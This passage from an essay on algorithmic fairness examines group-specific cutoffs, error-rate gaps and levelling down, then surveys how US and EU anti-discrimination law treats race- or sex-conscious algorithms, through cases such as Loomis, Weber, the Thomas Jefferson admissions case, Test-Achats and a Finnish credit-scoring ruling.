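Defenders of separate cutoffs can reply that the two groups' prospects only look equal. If instructors fail B's students unfairly, the course's records understate how well those students do. Someone in B with a recorded chance of 45% might have a 55% chance under fair marking, so accepting her would correct an error. This is a good reply where there is evidence of bias, but it justifies shifting the cutoff only enough to correct the error, which may be more or less than parity requires. It also raises a problem for equal opportunity, which uses the same records to identify the people who would have finished. Hardt and colleagues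 acknowledge that their method needs a reliable measure of the outcome.

Another reply is to accept the estimates but point out, as Eidelson does, that equal records can reflect unequal effort, for instance when one applicant went to a bad school and another had private tutors. The philosopher Grant, discussed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness, adds that disadvantage makes it hard for people to prove themselves. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a reliable borrower who lives in one struggles to show that she is an exception. This is a strong argument for considering people's circumstances but a weaker one for considering their group. Some people in A also went to bad schools, and a course with records of its applicants' schools can take account of this directly. Group membership is most useful when an institution has poor records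 of the disadvantage itself.

The value of a place may also differ between groups. Robert Long, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that fairness means giving equal weight to the harm errors do, so cutoffs should differ where an error harms one group more. Setting bail too high, for example, may hurt people in a disadvantaged group more. On this view the institution has a different *c* for each group and does not aim for parity. If the course decides that a place is worth giving to someone in B with a 45% chance, it chooses the same people as under parity. But if those 30 people had a 40% chance, parity would still require the course to accept them and Long's argument would not. Long's argument therefore supports different cutoffs more than it supports equal selection rates.

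### What a gap in error rates means

Supporters of equal error rates can make the same objection to a single cutoff. It treats people with the same *p* alike, but the course then accepts 78% of the finishers in A and only 53% of those in B. On this view, any two people who would finish deserve equal chances of a place. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. By that principle, the single cutoff is unfair if finishing the course is the feature that justifies a place.

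However, a gap like this can appear even when every estimate is right. Group A has more people far above the cutoff, so more of its finishers are easy to recognise. When base rates differ, no imperfect predictor can be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates across them. Darlington proved a similar result about tests in 1971. Under the single cutoff in Broward County, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. That is a serious burden on innocent people, but it does not show that the court applied a harsher standard to Black defendants.

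The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that such gaps need not be unfair even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Chance then sends the people to two rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
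| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 30% | 40% |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 10% | 40% |

Nobody has been unfair to the people in Room B, whose coins are just harder to predict. Hedden concludes from the example that ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal error rates and equal selection rates, are not necessary for an algorithm to be fair. The example does not rule out the eleventh, calibration within groups.

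Several philosophers reply that this example leaves out what matters. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a person's 45% comes from other people's records. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness conditions. Others object that nobody has oppressed the people in Room B. Lazar and Stone, also discussed in the encyclopedia's survey, think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races, but replies that one fair case that violates a condition is enough to show that fairness does not require it.

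As a possible compromise, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes matching members of the two groups who are alike in everything except the protected attribute, then checking error rates and the reliability of predictions among the matched pairs. Matching removes gaps that come only from a different mix of applicants. Critics answer that race also shapes people's schooling, income and contact with the police, so comparing matched pairs may miss much of race's effect.

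Equal error rates can also hide discrimination. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) describes a jury that convicts Black defendants on weaker evidence than it requires for white ones. If prosecutors also charge Black people on flimsy evidence, many Black defendants are obviously innocent and the jury acquits them. The share of innocent defendants convicted can then be the same for both races, even though each Black defendant faces a biased jury. Di Bello and colleagues would give every innocent person the same risk of conviction and also ask whether race causes any difference in that risk.

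A single cutoff does not guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains everyone with a risk of at least 30%, in a place where 20% of defendants in each group, Black and white, would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to divide Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but assigns every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants. A large gap in error rates would be a good reason to investigate this official.

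Hedden's argument is about predictions. He suggests that if accurate predictions lead to unjust results, the best response may be to change society, for example through reparations or tax reform, or to set different risk cutoffs for different groups. He and his critics therefore disagree more about whether an unequal result makes the algorithm itself unfair than about what institutions should do.

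### Levelling down

An institution can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a serious problem for any view that values equality for its own sake. The formula for the best cutoffs involves levelling down, because it raises one group's cutoff as well as lowering the other's.

Suppose the ten people in A with a 45% chance of finishing the course had a 52% chance. A single cutoff of 50% would accept them. Under parity, the most accurate rule raises A's cutoff to 55% and refuses them, which loses only 0.4 correct decisions on average. To accept them and still satisfy parity, the course would have to accept ten people from B with a 20% chance, which would lose six. If the course has room for everyone, nobody in B gains from the ten refusals.

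Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that gaps are often closed by making the better-off group worse off. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but requires extra scans. If a gap remains when further flagging would produce too many false alarms, they can still close it by telling some white patients that they are at low risk. The rates of missed cancer then match, but more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

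Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. To equalise selection rates, the software raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Users could easily miss this because developers usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's rate. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by detecting fewer true cases, on average, in every group.

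Critics of levelling down recommend setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital could require the system to catch at least 85% of cancers in every group, and change nothing for groups already above that level. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can enforce such minimums. If the training course set a minimum selection rate of 60%, it would accept 70 people from A and 60 from B. The ten people in A who would lose their places under exact parity would keep them, and a gap of ten percentage points would remain. The levelling-down objection is therefore strong against exact parity, but it barely weakens the case for a lower cutoff in B.

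Minimum rates, however, protect a group as a whole and not each person in it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that even a rule meant to help the worst-off group can make the worst-off individuals worse off. Minimum rates also don't increase the number of places available. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes needless levelling down by software from losses that scarcity makes unavoidable. A hospital can often pay for more scans, but a course with 90 places can accept more people from B only by refusing people from A, some of whom have better prospects.

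## The argument that US law leaves room for it

Setting a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to narrow a gap between groups, but it is also the use of a protected attribute that is hardest to defend under US law. Several legal scholars think engineers have concluded too much from this. They argue that not every breach of treatment parity is disparate treatment, and that an employer or agency can sometimes justify disparate treatment when it does occur.

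### Using race to choose the features

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, concedes that a state probably can't use a different cutoff for each race. If it labels white defendants "high risk" from a score of six and Black defendants only from a score of eight, judges will apply strict scrutiny and the policy will probably fail. But she thinks a state may be able to use race to decide which other features its model should consider.

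Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A model with two tracks could use housing for white defendants and leave it out for Black defendants. Similarly, an unusual name on a social network may suggest a fake account among users of European descent, but many Native American families value unique names, so a system that ignores this difference will flag real people. A two-track model treats people differently by race in one sense, but in another it treats them alike, because it uses only relevant features for everyone.

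Hellman supports the second description with two practices that courts have allowed without strict scrutiny. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas let the Census require people to state their race or face a fine, because collecting information is different from acting on it. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a federal appeals court found no violation when police in New York State sought out Black residents after a victim described her attacker as Black. The police were generalising about the reliability of witnesses, not about Black people. Hellman concludes that a racial classification is disparate treatment only if it affects someone directly and rests on a generalisation about a racial group. In her view, using race to set the weight given to housing does neither.

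The claim about direct effects is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose unstable housing raises a white man's estimated risk from 20% to 35% but leaves a Black man's at 20%, and the court detains anyone above 30%. Two men whose files differ only in race then get different decisions. Nothing comparable happens to someone who fills in a census form. It is also hard to treat unstable housing as a sign of risk in white people but not in Black people without generalising about both groups. A witness's description, by contrast, is evidence about one offender.

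Hellman says only that the question is open, because the Supreme Court has ruled on neither practice and she allows that the case law may have no coherent rationale. Her argument also covers less than the case for accuracy requires. It would not cover a public lender that raised its risk estimate for every Black borrower to correct an underestimate, because the lender would be generalising about Black borrowers.

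### Sex in a sentencing score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason to use sex. Wisconsin's version of COMPAS, unlike the one in Broward County, took a defendant's sex into account, and Eric Loomis argued that this had tainted his sentence. The court disagreed, reasoning that if including gender makes the score more accurate, it "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose". The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

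*Loomis* is a weak precedent because it concerned due process, the right to a fair procedure. The constitutional limits on sorting people by sex come mainly from the Equal Protection Clause, which Loomis did not invoke. Starr argues that this clause forbids what the *Loomis* court approved. On her reading of the Supreme Court's cases, a statistical generalisation about men and women cannot justify treating an individual differently, even if it is true. *Craig v. Boren* supports her, because the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's beer law despite an eleven-to-one difference in arrests.

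A defender of COMPAS could reply that the beer law treated all young men alike, while COMPAS combines sex with a criminal record and much else, so a man with a clean record can still get a low score. The score is therefore a better guide to each man than the beer law was. But he still scores higher than a woman with the same record, and Starr objects to that difference.

### Repairing a flawed model

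Kim (2022) thinks many defenders of race-conscious algorithms should ask whether a use of race discriminates against anyone before they ask whether it qualifies as lawful affirmative action. She argues that much of what engineers do to fix a biased model doesn't discriminate against anyone.

In one of Kim's examples, an employer discovers that supervisors have marked down Black employees who are as productive as their colleagues, so its engineers remove these evaluations from the training data. They act because of a racial pattern, and some white applicants lose an advantage, but Kim says nobody is entitled to a model that unfairly favours them. She says the same about collecting more data on a group with few records, or predicting a different outcome because the first one reflected bias. None of these changes requires the finished model to use anyone's race.

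Recruitment cases support Kim's argument. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a post nationally to attract diverse applicants and then hired a woman. A federal appeals court held that the only harm to white men was that they "must compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants", which is not an injury the law recognises. Kim distinguishes *Ricci* on similar grounds. New Haven's firefighters had spent months studying for an announced exam, whereas future applicants have no claim to be judged by a previous model.

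Kim also thinks that some models may lawfully receive race as an input when they make predictions. She cites a footnote by Justice Lewis Powell in *Bakke*, the Court's 1978 decision on medical school admissions. Powell wrote that if a school considered race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance, there might be "no 'preference' at all". Causation is a difficulty for this view, because the Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that a factor caused a decision if changing that factor alone would have changed the outcome. This is easy to test on a model with a race column, by changing the entry and rerunning the model.

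Kim replies that this is the wrong test for software. An algorithm has no motives, so a court should ask what would have happened if the designers had never considered race. That question has no single answer, because the designers might have picked other data, other features or another type of model. Researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the results for other people with "surprising frequency". A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily show that she would otherwise have got the job.

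This argument works best when race influenced many small choices over months of development, and it is weak when race is a column in the data or an explicit constraint. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, points out that a rejected applicant's lawyers could delete the constraint and rerun the program with nothing else changed. If the program then selects her, she has a very strong case. A careful employer may already have produced this evidence, because the obvious way to find out whether race improves a model is to build one without it. Under Title VII, she also needs to show only that race was a motivating factor. Kim accepts that the law on race as an input is uncertain, and that adjusting scores to reach fixed proportions is probably unlawful.

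### Voluntary affirmative action at work

Unlike Kim, Bent accepts that an employer has, on the face of it, committed disparate treatment if it tells its software to pick good employees subject to a racial fairness constraint, because a human gave the instruction. He looks for a defence in two Supreme Court decisions on voluntary affirmative action.

*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned a Kaiser Aluminum plant where Black workers held 1.83% of the skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union set up a training programme and reserved half its places for Black workers until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker passed over for Black colleagues with less seniority, sued under Title VII and lost. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court extended this ruling to sex. A public agency had considered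 sex when it promoted Diane Joyce over Paul Johnson, in a job category where it hoped to give women 3 of 55 expected openings.

Under these decisions, the employer must point to a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category. Its plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, for example by firing them or barring their advancement, and any plan that sets aside a specific number of jobs must be temporary.

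Bent thinks most algorithmic constraints would leave other workers' opportunities sufficiently intact, and that employers would find it harder to show an imbalance in their workforce. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of mostly male applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company could probably have shown an imbalance, because men have long dominated technology jobs. But an employer with a balanced workforce could not do so, even if tests showed that its new model would turn away most Black applicants. Bent would let that employer act once testing revealed a gap large enough to begin a disparate-impact case, though the Supreme Court has never gone that far. Bent relied partly on EEOC rules that allowed affirmative action against potential as well as actual adverse impact, and the agency has since withdrawn its guidance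 on the subject.

In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a federal appeals court said that a hiring procedure designed in advance to open opportunities to a whole group can be affirmative action, while throwing out results afterwards because of their racial make-up falls under *Ricci*. An employer relying on Bent's argument should therefore add the constraint before anyone applies.

Algorithmic affirmative action would also have to avoid violating the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex, which Congress passed after both decisions. Bent believes it can. One reason, Kim suggests, is that a model working from CVs may not count as a "test", since applicants do not perform any task for it. That argument would not help an employer that scores an aptitude exam, however large the imbalance in its workforce.

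*Weber* and *Johnson* still offer a defence to an employer with a stark imbalance and a flexible plan that ends at a set date or target. Lower courts must follow them until the Supreme Court overrules them. Both cases interpret Title VII, so they do not help a lender, and a public employer must also satisfy the Constitution. Kim's practical objection to Bent is that if every correction for racial bias needs this defence, an employer that only wants to remove bad data must first prove an imbalance it may not have, and might decide not to look for bias at all.

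### Measured remedies for past discrimination

Public bodies face the Constitution's stricter rules on race. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that most fairness techniques would fail under the university admissions cases, which required individual consideration and barred fixed numerical weights for race. A lower cutoff for one group works much like the 20 points that the University of Michigan automatically added to the scores of underrepresented minority applicants.

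They find a better fit in cases about government contracts. Federal, state and local agencies have reserved contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities, or given them an advantage in bidding. Courts have long permitted these explicit preferences, according to a summary of the argument by Stanford HAI, a university institute. The agency has to show that it shares responsibility for past discrimination, and match the remedy to that responsibility. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that 30% of the value of city contracts go to minority-owned subcontractors, because Richmond lacked adequate evidence for it. A number can help to justify a racial preference in contracting, although a precise number made such preferences more suspect in admissions.

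Suppose minority-owned firms win contracts 10 percentage points less often than comparable firms, and a study attributes four of those points to the city's own past discrimination. On Ho and Xiang's theory, the city might adjust its scoring algorithm to close four points of the gap but not all ten.

This basis has partly survived *Students for Fair Admissions*, which left room for remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination. But the evidence it requires is hard to produce. A racial gap alone does not prove that a government discriminated, and Kim points out that agencies have little desire to build a case against themselves. She adds that problems with algorithms usually arise because someone meant no harm but chose poor data or the wrong outcome to predict, which a search for past wrongdoing misses. If a city found such an error in a new system, that system would have no history of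 discrimination to measure.

### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effect

An institution can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving race out of the rule and choosing the rule partly for its racial results. For years the Supreme Court seemed to encourage this. Texas guaranteed university places to students in the top tenth of every high school class, hoping that segregated schools would produce a mixed student body. The Court raised no objection to the plan in *Fisher v. University of Texas*. Even Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, wrote that a state could favour small or new businesses to help people whom discrimination had kept out.

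But the Court has also held that a neutral rule is unconstitutional if officials adopt it because of the harm it will do to a racial group, and not merely in spite of it. In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Court added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman tries to reconcile the two lines of cases by distinguishing a ban on treating people differently by race from a ban on intending to harm them. Much then depends on whether a school that wants more Black students intends to harm the applicants who lose out because the number of places is fixed.

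*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* raised that question. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, replaced its test-based admissions system. Under the new policy, the school reserved places for the best students at each middle school in the district and considered factors such as family poverty and whether a student was still learning English. Admissions staff did not consider race. Offers to Black and Hispanic students nearly quadrupled, and offers to Asian American students fell.

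In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, upheld the policy by two votes to one, according to a law firm's analysis, *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County* (Bhabha, Hartz and colleagues, 2024). The court found no disproportionate harm to Asian American students because their share of offers was still higher than their share of applicants. Judge Toby Heytens warned that a ruling for the parents would make it hard to change any existing policy, including one that harms some groups by accident. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that the board had meant to change the school's racial composition.

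The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the Fourth Circuit had in effect held that "intentional discrimination is constitutional so long as it is not too severe". He would have compared an Asian American applicant's chances under the new policy with her chances under the old one.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places, and 400 of them belong to one group. That group gets 120 places under the old policy and 90 under the new one. Under the new policy it still has 45% of the places with 40% of the applicants, so the Fourth Circuit would see no harm. But each member's average chance has fallen from 30% to 22.5%, which is the harm Alito has in mind.

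### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the Fourth Circuit's comparison is the right one. *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* concerns four selective middle schools in a Maryland suburb of Washington. After consultants reviewed its admissions about ten years ago, the district began to consider poverty at applicants' schools, and Asian American students' share of places then fell. Parents sued in 2020, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), and the district soon adopted a new system that dropped the in-person exam.

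Under the new system, the district screens all students and holds a lottery among those who qualify. Part of the screening ranks each child's test scores against those of children from families with similar incomes. A child at a wealthier school therefore needs a higher score to enter the lottery, and the parents say that Asian American children are concentrated in such schools. The rule resembles a group-specific threshold, but it defines the groups by wealth rather than race, so it satisfies treatment parity with respect to race.

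A district judge dismissed the case in 2022. She found that Asian American students made up a larger share of those admitted than of applicants, and saw no evidence of discriminatory intent. The Fourth Circuit agreed that the parents had not plausibly alleged a disparate impact. The Supreme Court will now consider whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the targeted group as a whole made up a smaller share of those admitted than of applicants.

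The parents argue that under this test a government can set a racial target, meet it and avoid any inquiry into its motives, as long as it never mentions race. KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions* quotes their claim that the Fourth Circuit allows "some racial discrimination so long as it is done through a proxy". The school system calls its plan "a colorblind lottery" and says nothing in its history or purpose violates the Constitution. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) sides with the parents and argues that evidence of an unconstitutional motive should shift the burden of proof to the government. Somin is a law professor whose wife helped represent the challengers in the Virginia case.

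The parents' point about evasion is strong. A group can be over-represented among those admitted and still lose places because officials wanted fewer of its members. But the parents must also prove that officials wanted this, which is different from wanting to admit more poor children. News reports in October said the Court was expected to hear argument within months and rule by the end of June 2027.

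### What a ruling would mean for algorithms

The case does not involve software, so its consequences for algorithms can only be inferred. They would first affect public bodies, and private organisations that take federal money, when either chooses among race-blind models partly to narrow a racial gap.

If the Court keeps the Fourth Circuit's test, such choices would be fairly safe. Let π be a group's share of the applicants, *q* its approval rate and *q̄* the overall approval rate. The group's share of approvals is π*q*/*q̄*, which is at least π whenever *q* ≥ *q̄*. With two groups, an agency could narrow the gap in approval rates to impact parity without pushing the better-off group's share of approvals below its share of the applicants. It would fail the test only if it reversed the gap.

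A narrow ruling for the parents would revive their lawsuit without deciding that the admissions policy is unlawful. If the Court adopted Alito's comparison, almost any switch to a less discriminatory algorithm would count as harming someone when the number of places is fixed, because any places one group gained would be lost by another. Lawsuits would then depend on why the agency switched. An agency that dropped a feature because it was unreliable would be in a better position than one that tried fifty models and kept the one with the smallest racial gap. The Fourth Circuit gave the Virginia board credit for not using demographic models to justify its policy, but developers find less discriminatory models by comparing their results by race. A new algorithm would be harder to challenge because there would be no earlier version to compare it with, which would strengthen Kim's point about the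 missing baseline.

The Court could go further and hold that wanting to change the racial mix is enough to invalidate a neutral rule. It need not do so to answer the question it agreed to hear. Such a ruling would threaten any search by a public body for a less discriminatory algorithm, even one that produces a more accurate model. It would not directly bind private employers and lenders that take no federal money, but their opponents would still cite it in cases under Title VII and the credit laws.

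## How European law answers the same question

The outcome of the Montgomery County case may depend on what officials wanted. Motive matters much less in European Union law, which recognises direct and indirect discrimination. A claimant can prove either without showing that anyone meant to discriminate.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with that attribute at a particular disadvantage. These categories resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact, but in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues consider direct discrimination significantly broader than disparate treatment, which requires intent or an explicit classification.

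The law also allows different defences for direct and indirect discrimination. As Kelly-Lyth explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), an employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a suitable way to pursue a legitimate aim, that no less discriminatory option is available and that the practice balances both sides' interests acceptably. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only narrow exceptions listed in the legislation, chiefly for jobs that genuinely require a particular attribute. The rules on age are looser, and an employer can sometimes justify even an explicit age limit.

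In EU law, an accurate prediction is usually no defence to direct discrimination. Suppose a lender adds sex to its model, then approves a woman with an estimated 83% chance of repaying and refuses a man with an otherwise identical file and an estimate of 74%. The man could claim direct sex discrimination, and the lender could not defeat the claim by proving both estimates right.

Accuracy is a stronger defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects that an employer with an accurate model will usually be able to argue that no human method works as well. Kelly-Lyth is less willing to trust accuracy scores. Suppose a model has learned that successful employees speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, and that fewer women than men do these things. The people it recommends do get promoted, but if the managers who promote them favour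 men, the model has partly predicted the managers' bias. Kelly-Lyth thinks courts could make the employer explain why these features matter for the job. An employer should also switch to an equally accurate but less biased model if it can reasonably obtain one.

### Insurance prices after *Test-Achats*

An EU directive of 2004 required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums and pay them the same benefits. But Article 5(2) let member states opt out if relevant and accurate data showed that sex was "a determining factor in the assessment of risk" (quoted in JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender*, 2011). Belgium used the opt-out in a law of December 2007. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged that law in the Belgian Constitutional Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the opt-out was valid.

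The Court struck down the exemption in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It reasoned that the directive was based on men and women being in comparable situations, since it prohibited differences in premiums based on sex. An exemption that states could keep indefinitely worked against that aim and was incompatible with the articles on sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt. Insurers now have to set prices that average out the difference between the sexes.

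The result is close to that of *Manhart*, but it protects people who buy insurance privately, whereas *Manhart* concerned an employer's pension plan. The Court relied on a conflict between the exemption and a rule the legislature had already adopted, and objected in particular that the exemption had no time limit. This reasoning is narrower than the principle for which legal scholars often cite the judgment, that insurers may not price by sex even when sex helps to predict claims. The ruling did not cover age, so insurers can still charge young drivers more.

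### A Finnish credit score

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no record of missed payments and that the company relied on a score from an outside provider without asking about his income. The provider awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the applicant's sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The man spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area, and he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

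Svea Ekonomi defended its method on economic grounds, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning direct discrimination on several grounds at once, and threatened a €100,000 fine if the company did not change its practice within six months. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did. In a parallel case, Finland's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the applicant, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

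The tribunal had two objections, and they lead to different rules. The first was that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman, which would rule out any model in which sex changes the result. The second was that the company had judged him entirely by statistics about other people. This resembles the moral argument about individuality, and a lender could meet it by adding his payment history to the model without removing his sex. According to AlgorithmWatch, the ruling means that lenders may use only scores that include the person's own credit history, which addresses the second objection. But a lender whose model used both credit history and sex would still face the first.

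Finnish law also protects more people than EU law requires. The EU's directives cover race and sex in both employment and services, but age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment. They do not list language or place of residence.

### When a proxy counts as the attribute

The Finnish score used sex openly, whereas most lenders leave it out and use features that correlate with it. Lawyers usually treat the resulting gaps as indirect discrimination, which a lender can try to justify. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that some algorithmic bias is instead direct discrimination. If they are right, a lender using such an algorithm could not defend it by pointing to its accuracy.

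The clearest route is through criteria that are "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* reviews how courts have drawn the line:

| Criterion | Attribute | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (*Dekker*) | Sex | Yes |
| Reaching state pension age, when this was 60 for women and 65 for men (*James v Eastleigh*, UK) | Sex | Yes |
| Wearing large, conspicuous signs of belief at work (*WABE*) | Religion | Probably |
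| Wearing any visible sign of belief at work (*WABE*) | Religion | No |
| Country of birth (*Jyske Finans*) | Ethnic origin | No |

UK courts look for an exact correspondence, which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool let people of pension age in free, so among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay. The European Court of Justice is less strict. A ban on large signs also affects people who wear large political badges, but the Court noted that some religions require a head covering.

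Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases mostly fit a counterfactual test. A woman could say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex, whereas someone born abroad cannot say that her ethnic origin determined her country of birth. They then ask whether the proxy significantly influenced the result. A model may contain enough information to reconstruct someone's sex without that information significantly influencing its output.

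To show how an auditor might look for such proxies, they examined census records on 48,842 Americans, a fuller version of the data that Lipton and colleagues used. The best candidate was each person's relationship to the householder. Almost all those recorded as "husband" were male and almost all those recorded as "wife" were female, so a model that scored the two differently would almost certainly discriminate directly. Everyone born in Laos was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but only 23 people were born there, and after *Jyske Finans* a court is unlikely to treat birthplace as race.

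A combination of features can also reveal a protected attribute that none of them reveals alone. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance does not reveal an applicant's sex, but attendance combined with age may. Nobody knows how complicated a combination courts will accept.

This theory probably covers only a small share of learned correlations. It could plausibly cover Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". But a man who had coached a women's team might also have that word on his CV, so it could fail a test of exact correspondence with sex. A car insurer whose model found that part-time workers drive more safely would be using a feature that only correlates with sex. Its customers would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify.

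A second way to establish direct discrimination is to examine the decision-maker's mental process. A manager who marks women down because of their sex discriminates directly, and the UK Supreme Court has accepted that this can happen unconsciously. EU judges have been less explicit about unconscious discrimination. A model trained on that manager's assessments may reproduce the bias, but it has no mental process for a court to examine, and existing cases offer no clear test for software.

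### The limits on positive action

The ban on direct discrimination protects men as well as women, so an employer that sets a lower cutoff for women needs an exception. EU law offers one for positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. Member states may permit such measures but generally do not have to, and some national laws do not extend the exception to private companies. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether fairness corrections could qualify as positive action.

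The Court of Justice has interpreted the exception strictly, beginning with *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen*. Managers in the parks department of the German city of Bremen wanted to promote Kalanke, but the staff committee objected and the post had to go to the other finalist, Heike Glissmann (Brems 1995, *Case Law*). The two were equally qualified, and women were under-represented at that pay grade. The Court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond equal opportunity and imposed equal results instead.

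Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted a similar preference because it had a saving clause, which allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. But a preference can only decide between candidates who are equally qualified. In *Katarina Abrahamsson and Leif Anderson v Elisabet Fogelqvist* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court has been more permissive about outreach and training. In *Badeck* (2000), it also allowed minimum percentages of women based on their share of graduates and students in each discipline, provided that nobody received an automatic preference.

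Group-specific thresholds fit these rules badly. If a model scores a woman at 0.90 and a man at 0.92, she could get the job under a lower cutoff for women even though his score is higher. Weerts and colleagues think an employer might lawfully treat scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal and prefer the under-represented group within that band. But judges would have to accept that scores within the band reflect equal qualifications, and someone with real power to decide otherwise would have to review each case. The employer would also have to show that the group was under-represented and that the size of the preference was proportionate.

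In the training course described earlier, much depends on the number of places. When the course can expand, equal selection rates mean accepting people from group B with a 45% chance of finishing and refusing people from group A with the same chance. If the places were jobs, a court might accept this as a tie-break, provided there was a saving clause. With only 90 places, the course would refuse some people with an 80% chance in favour of people with a 45% chance, which is much closer to the Swedish rule.

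### Correction or preference?

Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections do not need the exception. They say that calling a correction a preference assumes the uncorrected system was neutral, and they challenge that assumption for the data, the model and the decision rule.

Data can mismeasure the outcome, for example when biased recruiters have underrated women. Weerts and colleagues, like Kim, think that correcting such an error requires some attention to group membership but does not give anyone preferential treatment.

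A model can also work less well for a minority. The developers of the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. In a non-binding 2023 opinion, the Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

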